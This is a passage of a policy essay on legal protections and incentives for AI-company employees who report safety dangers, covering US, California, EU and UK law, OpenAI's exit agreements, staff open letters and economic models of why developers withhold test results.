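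Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that such definitions matter. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covered contractors' employees.

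The bill also leaves out breaches of state law. A worker who told a federal agency that her employer had ignored SB 53 would have no federal protection unless the facts also showed a breach of federal law or a poor response to a serious danger. A proposed federal package could close this gap. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, so breaking those rules would be a federal violation, which the whistleblower bill covers. But if Congress passed the package without the whistleblower bill, and the package overrode SB 53's staff provisions, workers could have less protection than they do now.

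The bill does not mention equity, and lawyers disagree about whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee has not yet earned. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Take an engineer who earns $550,000, half of it in shares, and who wins her case after two years without work:

- Double back pay on salary alone: 2 × 2 × $275,000 = $1.1 million
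- Double back pay including equity: 2 × 2 × $550,000 = $2.2 million

The smaller sum would replace only the pay she lost over the two years, not any shares the company took back or any rise in the value of shares she never received. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets an employee recover equity she had already earned, but they want this written into the bill because someone deciding whether to report has to consider the worst case.

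Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. The bill does not address this. Gitau and colleagues would count the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and let the worker stay for up to two years, renewable while her case continues. The protection would start when she files a credible complaint, because winning three years later would be little help if she had already been deported.

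They also propose that courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. They present this as an existing California rule. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the rule applies under two particular laws, on labour rights and equal pay, so it may not help someone who reports an AI danger under SB 53.

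### Where the bill stands

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and does not seem to have moved since. Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The change of control may not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, though Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's Republican co-sponsors in the House, is also behind the wider AI package. He said in September that the package's parts could be combined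 for a vote in December, and the combined bill could include whistleblower protections.

### Employers' objections

AI companies worry that whistleblower laws will expose their trade secrets. LawAI agrees that a law protecting every disclosure about a frontier model would be a mistake. A company could hire a rival's engineer and have her reveal the rival's methods in a supposed safety complaint. Publishing details of a model's dangerous ability could also help a hostile government copy it.

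This objection mostly concerns public disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator reveals nothing to rivals unless the regulator leaks it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, protects people from lawsuits and prosecution if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law.

Like the older whistleblower laws, that immunity applies only to reports of suspected illegality. If the tester gives the Attorney General trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 forbids her employer to retaliate, but the company might still sue her for disclosing them. Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets. Her lawyer may therefore advise her to describe the danger without revealing the model's answers or the company's methods, and to include any suspected breach of the framework.

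Employers also fear weak or self-serving claims. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might report a vague danger so that his dismissal looks like retaliation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would lead more of them to take unfair advantage of the law. His group still wanted some protection for staff, so he was questioning only how far to extend it.

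The reasonable-cause requirement excludes baseless complaints, and a company that recorded an employee's poor work before the report can use those records in court. Excluding contractors is harder to defend on these grounds. A contractor has the same access to secrets as an employee working alongside them, and no obvious reason to lie more often. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways cover contractors as well as employees, although those industries also have trade secrets.

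### A safety researcher in California

Suppose the tester works in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. If the company's framework clearly requires a stronger safeguard, releasing the model would break SB 53, and she could report this under either California law. But if the company has just rewritten the framework to allow two failures in forty, and published its reasons, the release may be lawful.

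Section 1102.5 no longer helps her. SB 53 probably protects her, because testing for biological dangers almost certainly makes her a covered employee. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company might reply that the model only gave information already available online, and SB 53 excludes such information. Her best evidence against this is that the model corrected a deliberate mistake in the procedure, if no public source explains how to correct it.

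A worker covered by California's SB 53 is safer reporting to the state's Attorney General or a federal agency than to a member of Congress, who might not count as a "federal authority" because the law does not define the term. If the company then fires her, she can ask a court for a temporary order and sue for damages.

Her colleague who studies how chatbots affect lonely users is less well protected. If he finds that the model makes some users' delusions worse, he has probably found neither a breach of the law nor a catastrophic risk. He would be better protected in New York or London, and the federal bill would protect him if the company had not responded appropriately.

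### An outside evaluator

The next example is an evaluator in California who works for a non-profit. A developer gives her organisation early access to a model under a written agreement. She finds that the model can carry out a cyberattack on its own, and the developer's system card then claims that it cannot. That claim looks like a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids.

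SB 53's staff provisions do not cover an evaluator employed by a non-profit, because she does not work for the developer. Section 1102.5 gives her partial protection. Its text does not require the lawbreaker to be her employer, so it probably bars the non-profit from firing her for telling the Attorney General. But the law does little to stop the developer from ending her access, refusing to work with her organisation again or quietly asking for a different evaluator. Her manager may discourage the report because the non-profit depends on the developer's goodwill.

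The section also covers some businesses that use workers supplied by another firm. This might help a staffing agency contractor who works in the developer's office, but an independent evaluation group is probably not a labour supplier.

She has some protection from lawsuits, because trade secret immunity applies to anyone who reports suspected illegality to the government in confidence. If the developer repeated the false claim to investors, she could also report it to the SEC, and the developer could not lawfully use its confidentiality agreement to stop her. She would be better protected in the EU, because the Directive covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. Her coverage there might still be disputed if she worked under an unpaid partnership.

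### An engineer in the European Union

The third person is an engineer in the Paris office of an American developer. He learns that his company left a failed safety test out of its report to the AI Office about a model already on the market. He reports the omission anonymously through the AI Office's tool. Six weeks later his manager works out that he reported it and dismisses him.

The Directive still protects him, because it covers anonymous whistleblowers whose identity comes out later. Once he shows that he made the report and lost his job, the company must prove that it dismissed him for another reason. He can seek interim relief from a French court. The company cannot rely on his confidentiality agreement if he reasonably believed that he had to reveal the information to expose the breach.

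If the company uses the model only internally, the AI Act may not apply to it. The Directive would still protect him if he had reasonable grounds to believe that his report fell within its scope. If he had instead worked in San Francisco and told the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act, section 1102.5 would probably not have protected him, because it covers only breaches of American laws.

Many AI researchers in Europe work in London, which is outside the EU. An engineer there would rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act and would have to find a British regulator responsible for the problem.

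### Paying people to report

Protection from retaliation is meant to leave a whistleblower no worse off, but some laws also entitle her to a payment. The SEC pays a person 10–30% of the money it collects if she voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If the SEC collected $50 million from an AI company that had misled its investors, the whistleblower would receive $5 million to $15 million, enough to replace most engineers' lost shares.

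Rewards appear to bring in useful reports. In 2010 the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 14% of the frauds outside healthcare and 41% of those in healthcare, where another federal law often pays people for reporting fraud against the government. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole difference.

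Rewards also attract bad reports. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people and received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. It can cope with these reports because it has a large staff and clear rules about what counts as a violation, but a new AI office would at first lack both.

A larger problem for AI is that a reward set as a percentage of a fine pays nothing when there is no fine, as when the tester reports a lawful danger. SB 53 currently offers no reward even for reporting a breach. If it offered 30% of the fine, the maximum reward for one violation would be $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked far more, nearly $2 million in shares, when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

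Percentage rewards could also draw attention to the wrong problems. An employee who knew of both a misleading statement to investors and an unpublished pathogen result would have a strong financial reason to spend her time on the first. She might also wait for a small violation to grow before reporting it, because a bigger fine would mean a bigger reward. That delay could do much more harm if the violation involved a dangerous model than if it involved false accounts.

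Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that workers need a way to recover what they lose by coming forward. Such compensation is better suited to reports of lawful dangers, because the amount depends on the worker's losses instead of the company's wrongdoing. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a whistleblower's shares vest early, which they compare to the SEC's rewards. A government could also pay a fixed sum when independent experts confirm that a reported danger is serious, and pay more for earlier reports. It would need to protect the expert review from the companies' influence, and it would sometimes pay for warnings about dangers that the company was about to fix anyway.

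## When an employee may speak to the public

If the tester reports her finding to California's Attorney General and nobody acts before the release, she may want to tell a journalist or post about it herself. She would then lose most of the legal protection for reports to a government, and she would have to worry much more about any agreements she has signed. Until 2024, for example, OpenAI used its exit contracts to keep former staff quiet.

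### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which "vests" once an employee has worked for a set time. People who leave a company normally keep whatever has vested. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, described an OpenAI exit agreement that banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity.

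Piper's outlet, Vox, later obtained hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases it reviewed, the departing employee had seven days to find a lawyer and decide whether to sign or risk losing millions of dollars. Employees who kept their equity might still have been unable to sell it, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange and staff depended on the company for chances to sell. William Saunders complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had still not clarified whether it would exclude its critics from selling.

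According to Time, Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put at risk about $2 million in equity that he thought was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was then free to criticise OpenAI but still could not reveal its secrets, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

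OpenAI backed down on 23 May 2024, days after Piper's first report. It told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. If that is true, the threat alone kept people quiet. Quartz reported that OpenAI also promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees, so some may still have been unable to speak.

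Sam Altman said he had not known about the equity threat and should have. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed documents containing it. He may not have read the clause, but a chief executive is responsible for what he signs.

### The Right to Warn letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared twelve days after OpenAI's retreat. Eleven of its thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

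The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles. Saunders, who also signed, explained what information each principle covers and gave examples of companies and employees behaving well or badly.

| What the company would promise | Information covered | Saunders's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by threatening vested equity | Public facts, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential | Bad: OpenAI's exit agreements |
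| To provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information related to the concern | Good: a report reaches every director, a regulator and a government technical body at once. Bad: a phone line to one director, who can identify the caller |
| To let staff raise concerns in public | The same, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Good: staff post every month about their safety work, including its failures. Bad: the company quietly reprimands those who post bad news |
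| Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information after other routes have failed | All confidential information related to the concern | Good: an employee waits 30 days for a reply, gets none, and tells a reporter as little as she needs to. Bad: she never tries the anonymous route and posts intellectual property online |

Saunders counts anything non-public about a company as confidential, including a remark in a meeting. Trade secrets are the confidential information that would help a rival copy the system. The tester's two failures in forty are confidential, but nobody could build a model from them, so a company that accepted the principle on public criticism would probably have to let her publish them.

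The principle on publishing confidential information is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that staff should first use any adequate anonymous process that exists. A company will usually think its process is adequate, but an employee whose concern was just rejected may disagree. A fixed waiting period would help to resolve this disagreement, although 30 days is too long for a tester whose model will be released in 21 days.

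No frontier developer seems to have accepted all four principles. OpenAI's changes in May 2024 met much of the demand about criticism and equity. That October, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Both companies accept anonymous reports, but these go to the company first, whereas Saunders wanted outsiders to receive them at the same time. Meta, by contrast, obtained an arbitrator's order in 2025 that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company. No developer seems to have promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information when other routes fail.

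### Opinion, public facts and confidential facts

An employee's legal risk depends heavily on what she says. The tester could make any of these statements:

- **"I think my employer releases models too quickly."** This is an opinion and reveals nothing confidential. It could still break a non-disparagement agreement, and an at-will employer could dismiss her for it. The First Amendment would not help her, because it restricts the government and not private companies.
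- **"The system card mentions no test by an outside evaluator."** Anyone can check this public fact. The risks are much the same as for an opinion, but she must make sure that the fact really is public, since something all her colleagues know may never have left the company.
- **"The safeguard failed in two of my forty attempts."** This is a confidential fact. The company could dismiss her, sue her for breach of contract and ask a court to stop her from saying more. It could bring a further claim if the fact counts as a trade secret.

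Some statements are hard to classify. If an employee writes that a model's safeguards are "much worse than the system card suggests", readers will assume she has seen private results. The company may accuse her of revealing something confidential, even though she has given readers nothing they can check.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo, one of the 2024 signatories, made only one specific complaint in the *New York Times*, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain why the allegations were so thin. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether a person is barred from saying more or has nothing more to say.

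### Public disclosure in Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects a person who goes public about a breach of the AI Act if at least one of these conditions holds:

- She has reported the breach to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
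- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or has little chance of working, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

A tester in Paris must also have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that she needs to reveal it to expose the breach. She could therefore publish the failure rate, but probably not the phrasing that got past the safeguard. If she meets the conditions, she may disclose trade secrets. With the release three weeks away, she would have to rely on the danger being imminent. But the Directive would not protect her if the release broke no rule, however dangerous the model was.

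British law does cover lawful dangers to health and safety, but its tests for going public are stricter. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, she must not act for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- She has already raised the matter with her employer or the responsible regulator.
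- She reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for raising it with either of them.
- No official regulator is responsible for the matter, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence if she raised it there.

An employee can skip these steps if the problem is "exceptionally serious", as a weak safeguard against biological weapons probably would be. Going public must still be reasonable, and she could lose the protection if a newspaper pays her.

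The worker must also disclose information. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to show the kind of wrongdoing or danger that the law covers. An employee who leaves out confidential facts so that her employer cannot sue her may therefore lose whistleblower protection.

### Public disclosure in the United States

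Private-sector employees in the United States have almost no whistleblower protection if they go to the press. Gitau and colleagues say that letting employees disclose directly to the public would be unprecedented there, but government employees can already do so in some cases. In 2003, Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain overnight flights during a hijacking alert, and the government later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that he was unprotected because the law specifically prohibited his disclosure.

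The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not mention public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it in three situations: when the worker has reported the problem and seen no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They would exclude classified information. They argue that this would burden companies less than detailed regulation, because companies could keep innovating and staff could alert the public when something went wrong.

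The futility condition might cover more cases than intended. California's Attorney General has little power over a danger that breaks no law, so an employee could call almost any report of such a danger futile. Congress could reduce this problem by giving an agency the power to act on these reports and a deadline for doing so.

Disclosing trade secrets adds to the risk. The federal immunity covers confidential reports to officials or lawyers, and court filings under seal, but not telling a journalist or posting online.

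### When speaking out is right

Richard De George, a philosopher of business, set out the best-known moral conditions for whistleblowing in the 1980s. He had studied the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. An employee may go public if:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. She has told her immediate superior about it.
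3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has tried the other routes inside the company, including the board.

She has a duty to go public if two further conditions hold:

4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial person.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), the philosopher Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm. He discussed Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and testified about it only after the explosion, when the crew were already dead. Davis thought the duty to speak came from complicity, meaning the employee's own part in the wrong. On his theory, she must reveal what she knows if:

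1. She learned it through her work for an organisation that she belongs to voluntarily.
2. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
3. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks.
4. Both beliefs are justified and true.

Suppose the tester has complained to her manager, the compliance team and the board's safety committee, and the company releases the model anyway. The system card describes her test and reports that the safeguard held, without mentioning the two failures. She has no copies of the logs. The launch has gone so well that she doubts a newspaper story would change anything.

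On De George's account, she may go public, provided the weak safeguard threatens serious harm. She has no duty to do so, because she lacks documents and does not expect to succeed. On Davis's account, she must speak, because the company is using her work to mislead people about a biological danger. Resigning would not be enough, since her test would still be in the system card. But Davis allows her to tell a suitable representative of the public instead, so a report to the Attorney General might fulfil her duty.

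The results are reversed for a payroll colleague who receives the test logs in a misdirected email. De George's theory would require him to go public if managers and the board ignore him and he has good reason to expect that publicity would stop the release. He has no duty under Davis's theory because his work did not contribute to the false claim.

Davis seems to be right about the tester. De George's evidence condition has the odd result that a company can relieve its staff of a duty to speak by denying them access to the logs. The evidence should instead limit what the tester claims. She could state what she saw in her own forty attempts without claiming that the model will cause a catastrophe. But complicity cannot be the only source of a duty, because the payroll clerk is not complicit, yet could prevent serious harm and has the proof.

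### The staff letter of July 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatures later passed 1,200. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this work.

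This was very different from signing the 2024 letter. The signatories this time included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that her chief executive has also signed. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

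The signatories also agreed on less than readers might assume from how many signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the organisers for asking only for preparations and not spelling out the full threat, because this let people with different views sign. For the same reason, readers can infer little from a signature about how dangerous the signatory thinks AI is.

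John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it helps create common knowledge, meaning that people who share a worry also know that others share it. A researcher who thinks she is alone may stay silent, and a company that expects its rivals to race may see no point in slowing down. The letter could change both beliefs even though it contains no new test results.

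### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for three years, and Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had spent only four months of that time at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he still held equity in OpenAI.

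Coxon criticised the companies' strategy and did not allege a particular act of misconduct. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared the race would force it to cut corners. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

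Two of his former colleagues agreed with him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than humans acts as they intend. He also said the risk from present models is low, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

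Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

### What a public warning can prove

Critics told Axios that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. Those motives don't explain Coxon's behaviour well, because he gave up his Anthropic equity and attacked both companies. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people can give up a lot of money for a mistaken belief.

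Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet is more informative than his estimate of the risk. He works on the problem and would probably know if there were a plan. His estimate is a personal judgment, because nobody has a tested method for calculating the chance of human extinction. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to join a safety team, so widespread worry among its members may partly reflect who applied.

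A checkable fact can be much stronger evidence than an employee's alarm, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company is hiding a serious danger. An employee then resigns in alarm, which the reader thinks is 1.5 times as likely if the danger exists as if it does not. The odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. If the employee instead produced an authentic test log that was 20 times as likely if the danger existed, the odds would be 20 to 9, or about 69%. A reader can therefore take Coxon's warning seriously without changing her mind very much.

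A thousand signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions, because the signatories read the same research, talk to each other and use the same models. Testimony from ten people who had each run a different test might be stronger evidence than the signatures.

### Mistakes and dangerous details

An employee who goes public may be wrong. The tester might not know that another team had fixed the safeguard the day before. A false alarm could damage a careful company and make people less likely to believe the next warning, so she has good reason to ask her colleagues first and to describe only what she observed. The risk of error is a weak reason to forbid public warnings altogether, since managers make mistakes too, and the company has the records to correct hers. If her claim is specific, the company can answer it by publishing the later test, whereas it can do little about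 a vague claim except deny it.

The tester might also publish something that helps an attacker, and nobody can take it back. Her warning does not need to include the pathogen procedure, the model's correction or the phrasing that beat the safeguard. Saunders suggests that an independent body could receive the confidential details and then state publicly that it thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly. People could then rely on more than her word without seeing anything dangerous.

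The timing of the warning also affects this risk. Before the release, outside attackers cannot use the model unless they steal it, and managers can still delay the launch. A warning that the safeguard sometimes fails is therefore safer and more useful before the release than after.

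## Why companies stay silent, delay or exaggerate

Suppose the tester never speaks publicly, and her company's system card does not mention how often the safeguard failed. A suspicious reader might guess that the failure rate was high, since a company with a low rate would have published it. Under certain conditions, this inference means a company gains nothing by hiding a bad result, but AI developers mostly do not meet those conditions.

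### Why silence should give bad news away

The classic argument comes from the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in a paper from the same year. Imagine five companies whose models score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on a safety test, where 1 is the safest. Each company knows its own score. Customers know the five scores but not which company got which.

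If every company stays silent, customers assume each model has the average score, 0.5. The company with 0.9 does better by publishing its score. The other four then average 0.4, so the company with 0.7 publishes too. The remaining three average 0.3, so the company with 0.5 publishes, and the company with 0.3 does the same. The last company can stay silent, but customers now know that it scored 0.1. Economists call this unravelling.

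If unravelling always happened, nobody would need disclosure laws. It depends on these conditions:

- Publishing costs nothing.
- Customers can check what a company publishes.
- Everyone knows that the company has the information.

Publishing has a downside for AI companies, because test details can help rivals and attackers. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing does a company harm equivalent to 0.1 on that scale. Companies that score below 0.2 will then stay silent. A company at 0.2 would be left with 0.1 after publishing, which is also the average score of the silent companies. So when publishing does little harm, only the worst companies stay silent. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that all companies may still disclose if even the worst result is worth more than the harm from publishing it.

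Customers also have to notice what is missing and assume the worst. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice*, a review of this research, notes that restaurants usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the idea with a simple game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get such feedback because they seldom find out what a card left out.

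### When nobody knows whether a company has tested

In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the company has the information. Without that assumption, a silent company may be hiding a bad result or may never have run the test, and if it never ran the test, it cannot prove that.

Suppose again that safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each company has tested its model with probability *p*. A tested company publishes its score if the score is better than what people assume about silent companies. Call the dividing line *t*. The silent companies are then a mixture:

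- Untested companies make up 1 − *p* of all companies, and their average safety is 1/2.
- Tested companies that scored below *t* make up *p* × *t* of all companies, and their average safety is *t*/2.

A company that scored exactly *t* gains nothing by publishing and loses nothing, so *t* must equal the average safety of all silent companies:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

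Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction and collecting the terms gives:

*p*·*t*²/2 + (1 − *p*)·*t* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0

If half of all companies have tested, *t* is about 0.41. A company that knows its model scored 0.05 can stay silent, and people will treat the model as if it had scored about 0.41. If 90% have tested, *t* falls to about 0.24.

| Companies that have tested | Score below which they stay silent | Share of all companies hiding a result | Share of silent companies hiding a result |
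|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As more companies test, silent companies can hide less, because fewer of them have the innocent excuse of not having tested. But the number of companies hiding a result does not fall straight away. About a fifth of all companies hide one when half have tested, and about a fifth still do when 90% have. A testing requirement therefore works best when nearly every company complies and the public knows it.

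A company can publish some results and hide the fact that it has others. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes earlier models in which a company can reveal any part of its evidence. In these models, unravelling fails because outsiders do not know how much evidence exists and the company cannot prove that it has disclosed everything. If a system card reports twenty good results, for example, readers cannot tell whether the company ran twenty tests or thirty.

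A company can also hide how old a result is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a model in which people with recent observations pay to have them certified, while people with old ones stay silent. An AI developer whose last thorough test was on an earlier version of its system has a similar reason not to mention the test's date.

### The incentive not to look

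If a company has to publish whatever it finds, it may prefer not to test its model. Testing can help its reputation when it can choose what to publish. In the example where half the companies have tested, people treat an untested model as if it had scored 0.41. If its maker runs the test, it can publish a score above 0.41 and hide one below, so people will treat the model as a 0.59 on average. This improves the company's expected reputation by about 0.17.

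Now suppose the law makes companies publish every result, and the public believes they comply. The public rates an untested model 0.5. Tested models also average 0.5, because good and bad results cancel out. Testing no longer improves a company's expected reputation, but it still costs money.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, developed a fuller model in which companies also set prices. In this model, companies still gain something from testing under mandatory disclosure, but less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer of them test. They conclude that either rule could be better for society, since voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and the public hears more of the good news, even though companies can withhold bad results.

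This is a weaker argument for voluntary disclosure in AI than it may seem. In their model, a company decides how carefully to make its product before it learns the risk, so testing cannot lead to repairs, which are a large part of the reason to test an AI system. The people harmed in their model are customers, who can refuse to buy the product, but a stranger killed in an attack planned with a chatbot had no such choice.

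Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could also control testing perfectly, but their examples show that it cannot. American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A law on AI would also have to specify which tests to run, and developers could still avoid looking for dangers that those tests did not cover.

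Making companies liable only for dangers they know about discourages them from testing, just as it discourages them from monitoring users. California reduces this problem by also holding manufacturers liable for dangers they should have known about. Strict liability reduces it further, because a company that must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger gains little by not knowing. This does not help if the damage is more than the company can pay for.

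Companies may also avoid investigating incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes rely on lawyers more than on safety engineers and bury findings that could prove negligence, and it predicts the same in AI. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report a risk early. A good safe harbour would stop a plaintiff from using the report itself as evidence, but would not excuse a company that read the report and did nothing.

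### What the cigarette companies knew

Tobacco is the best-documented case of companies withholding a known danger. Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, describes a meeting of tobacco executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953, after research had linked smoking to cancer. According to a later Justice Department complaint, they agreed on "a concerted public relations campaign intended to preserve their profits".

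In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1994 its chief executive and those of six other tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe it was. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the industry had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades, and an appeals court upheld most of her decision.

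*Quality Disclosure and Certification* explains why unravelling did not lead the maker of the least harmful cigarette to publish its results. Telling customers that one brand was less deadly would also have told them that all brands were deadly, and the whole industry would have sold less. The same explanation could apply to AI if every developer's models share a fault.

Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, wants courts to ask AI executives what they knew and when. The comparison with tobacco companies is only partly fair, because they denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of AI companies have said for years that theirs might be. An AI company is more likely to admit the general danger but withhold a particular result.

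### Warnings between rivals

Competition can make a company delay a warning or ignore one. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, models two competing AI developers. Each has a private early-warning system, such as a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, and decides whether to fund a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The model assumes a developer may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger.

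The paper finds that both developers may set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race. In an invented example, a developer with no rivals might start the safety project once it saw a 20% chance of disaster, but wait for 60% if a rival were close behind. If both developers saw evidence of a 40% chance, neither would act, even though each would have acted without a rival.

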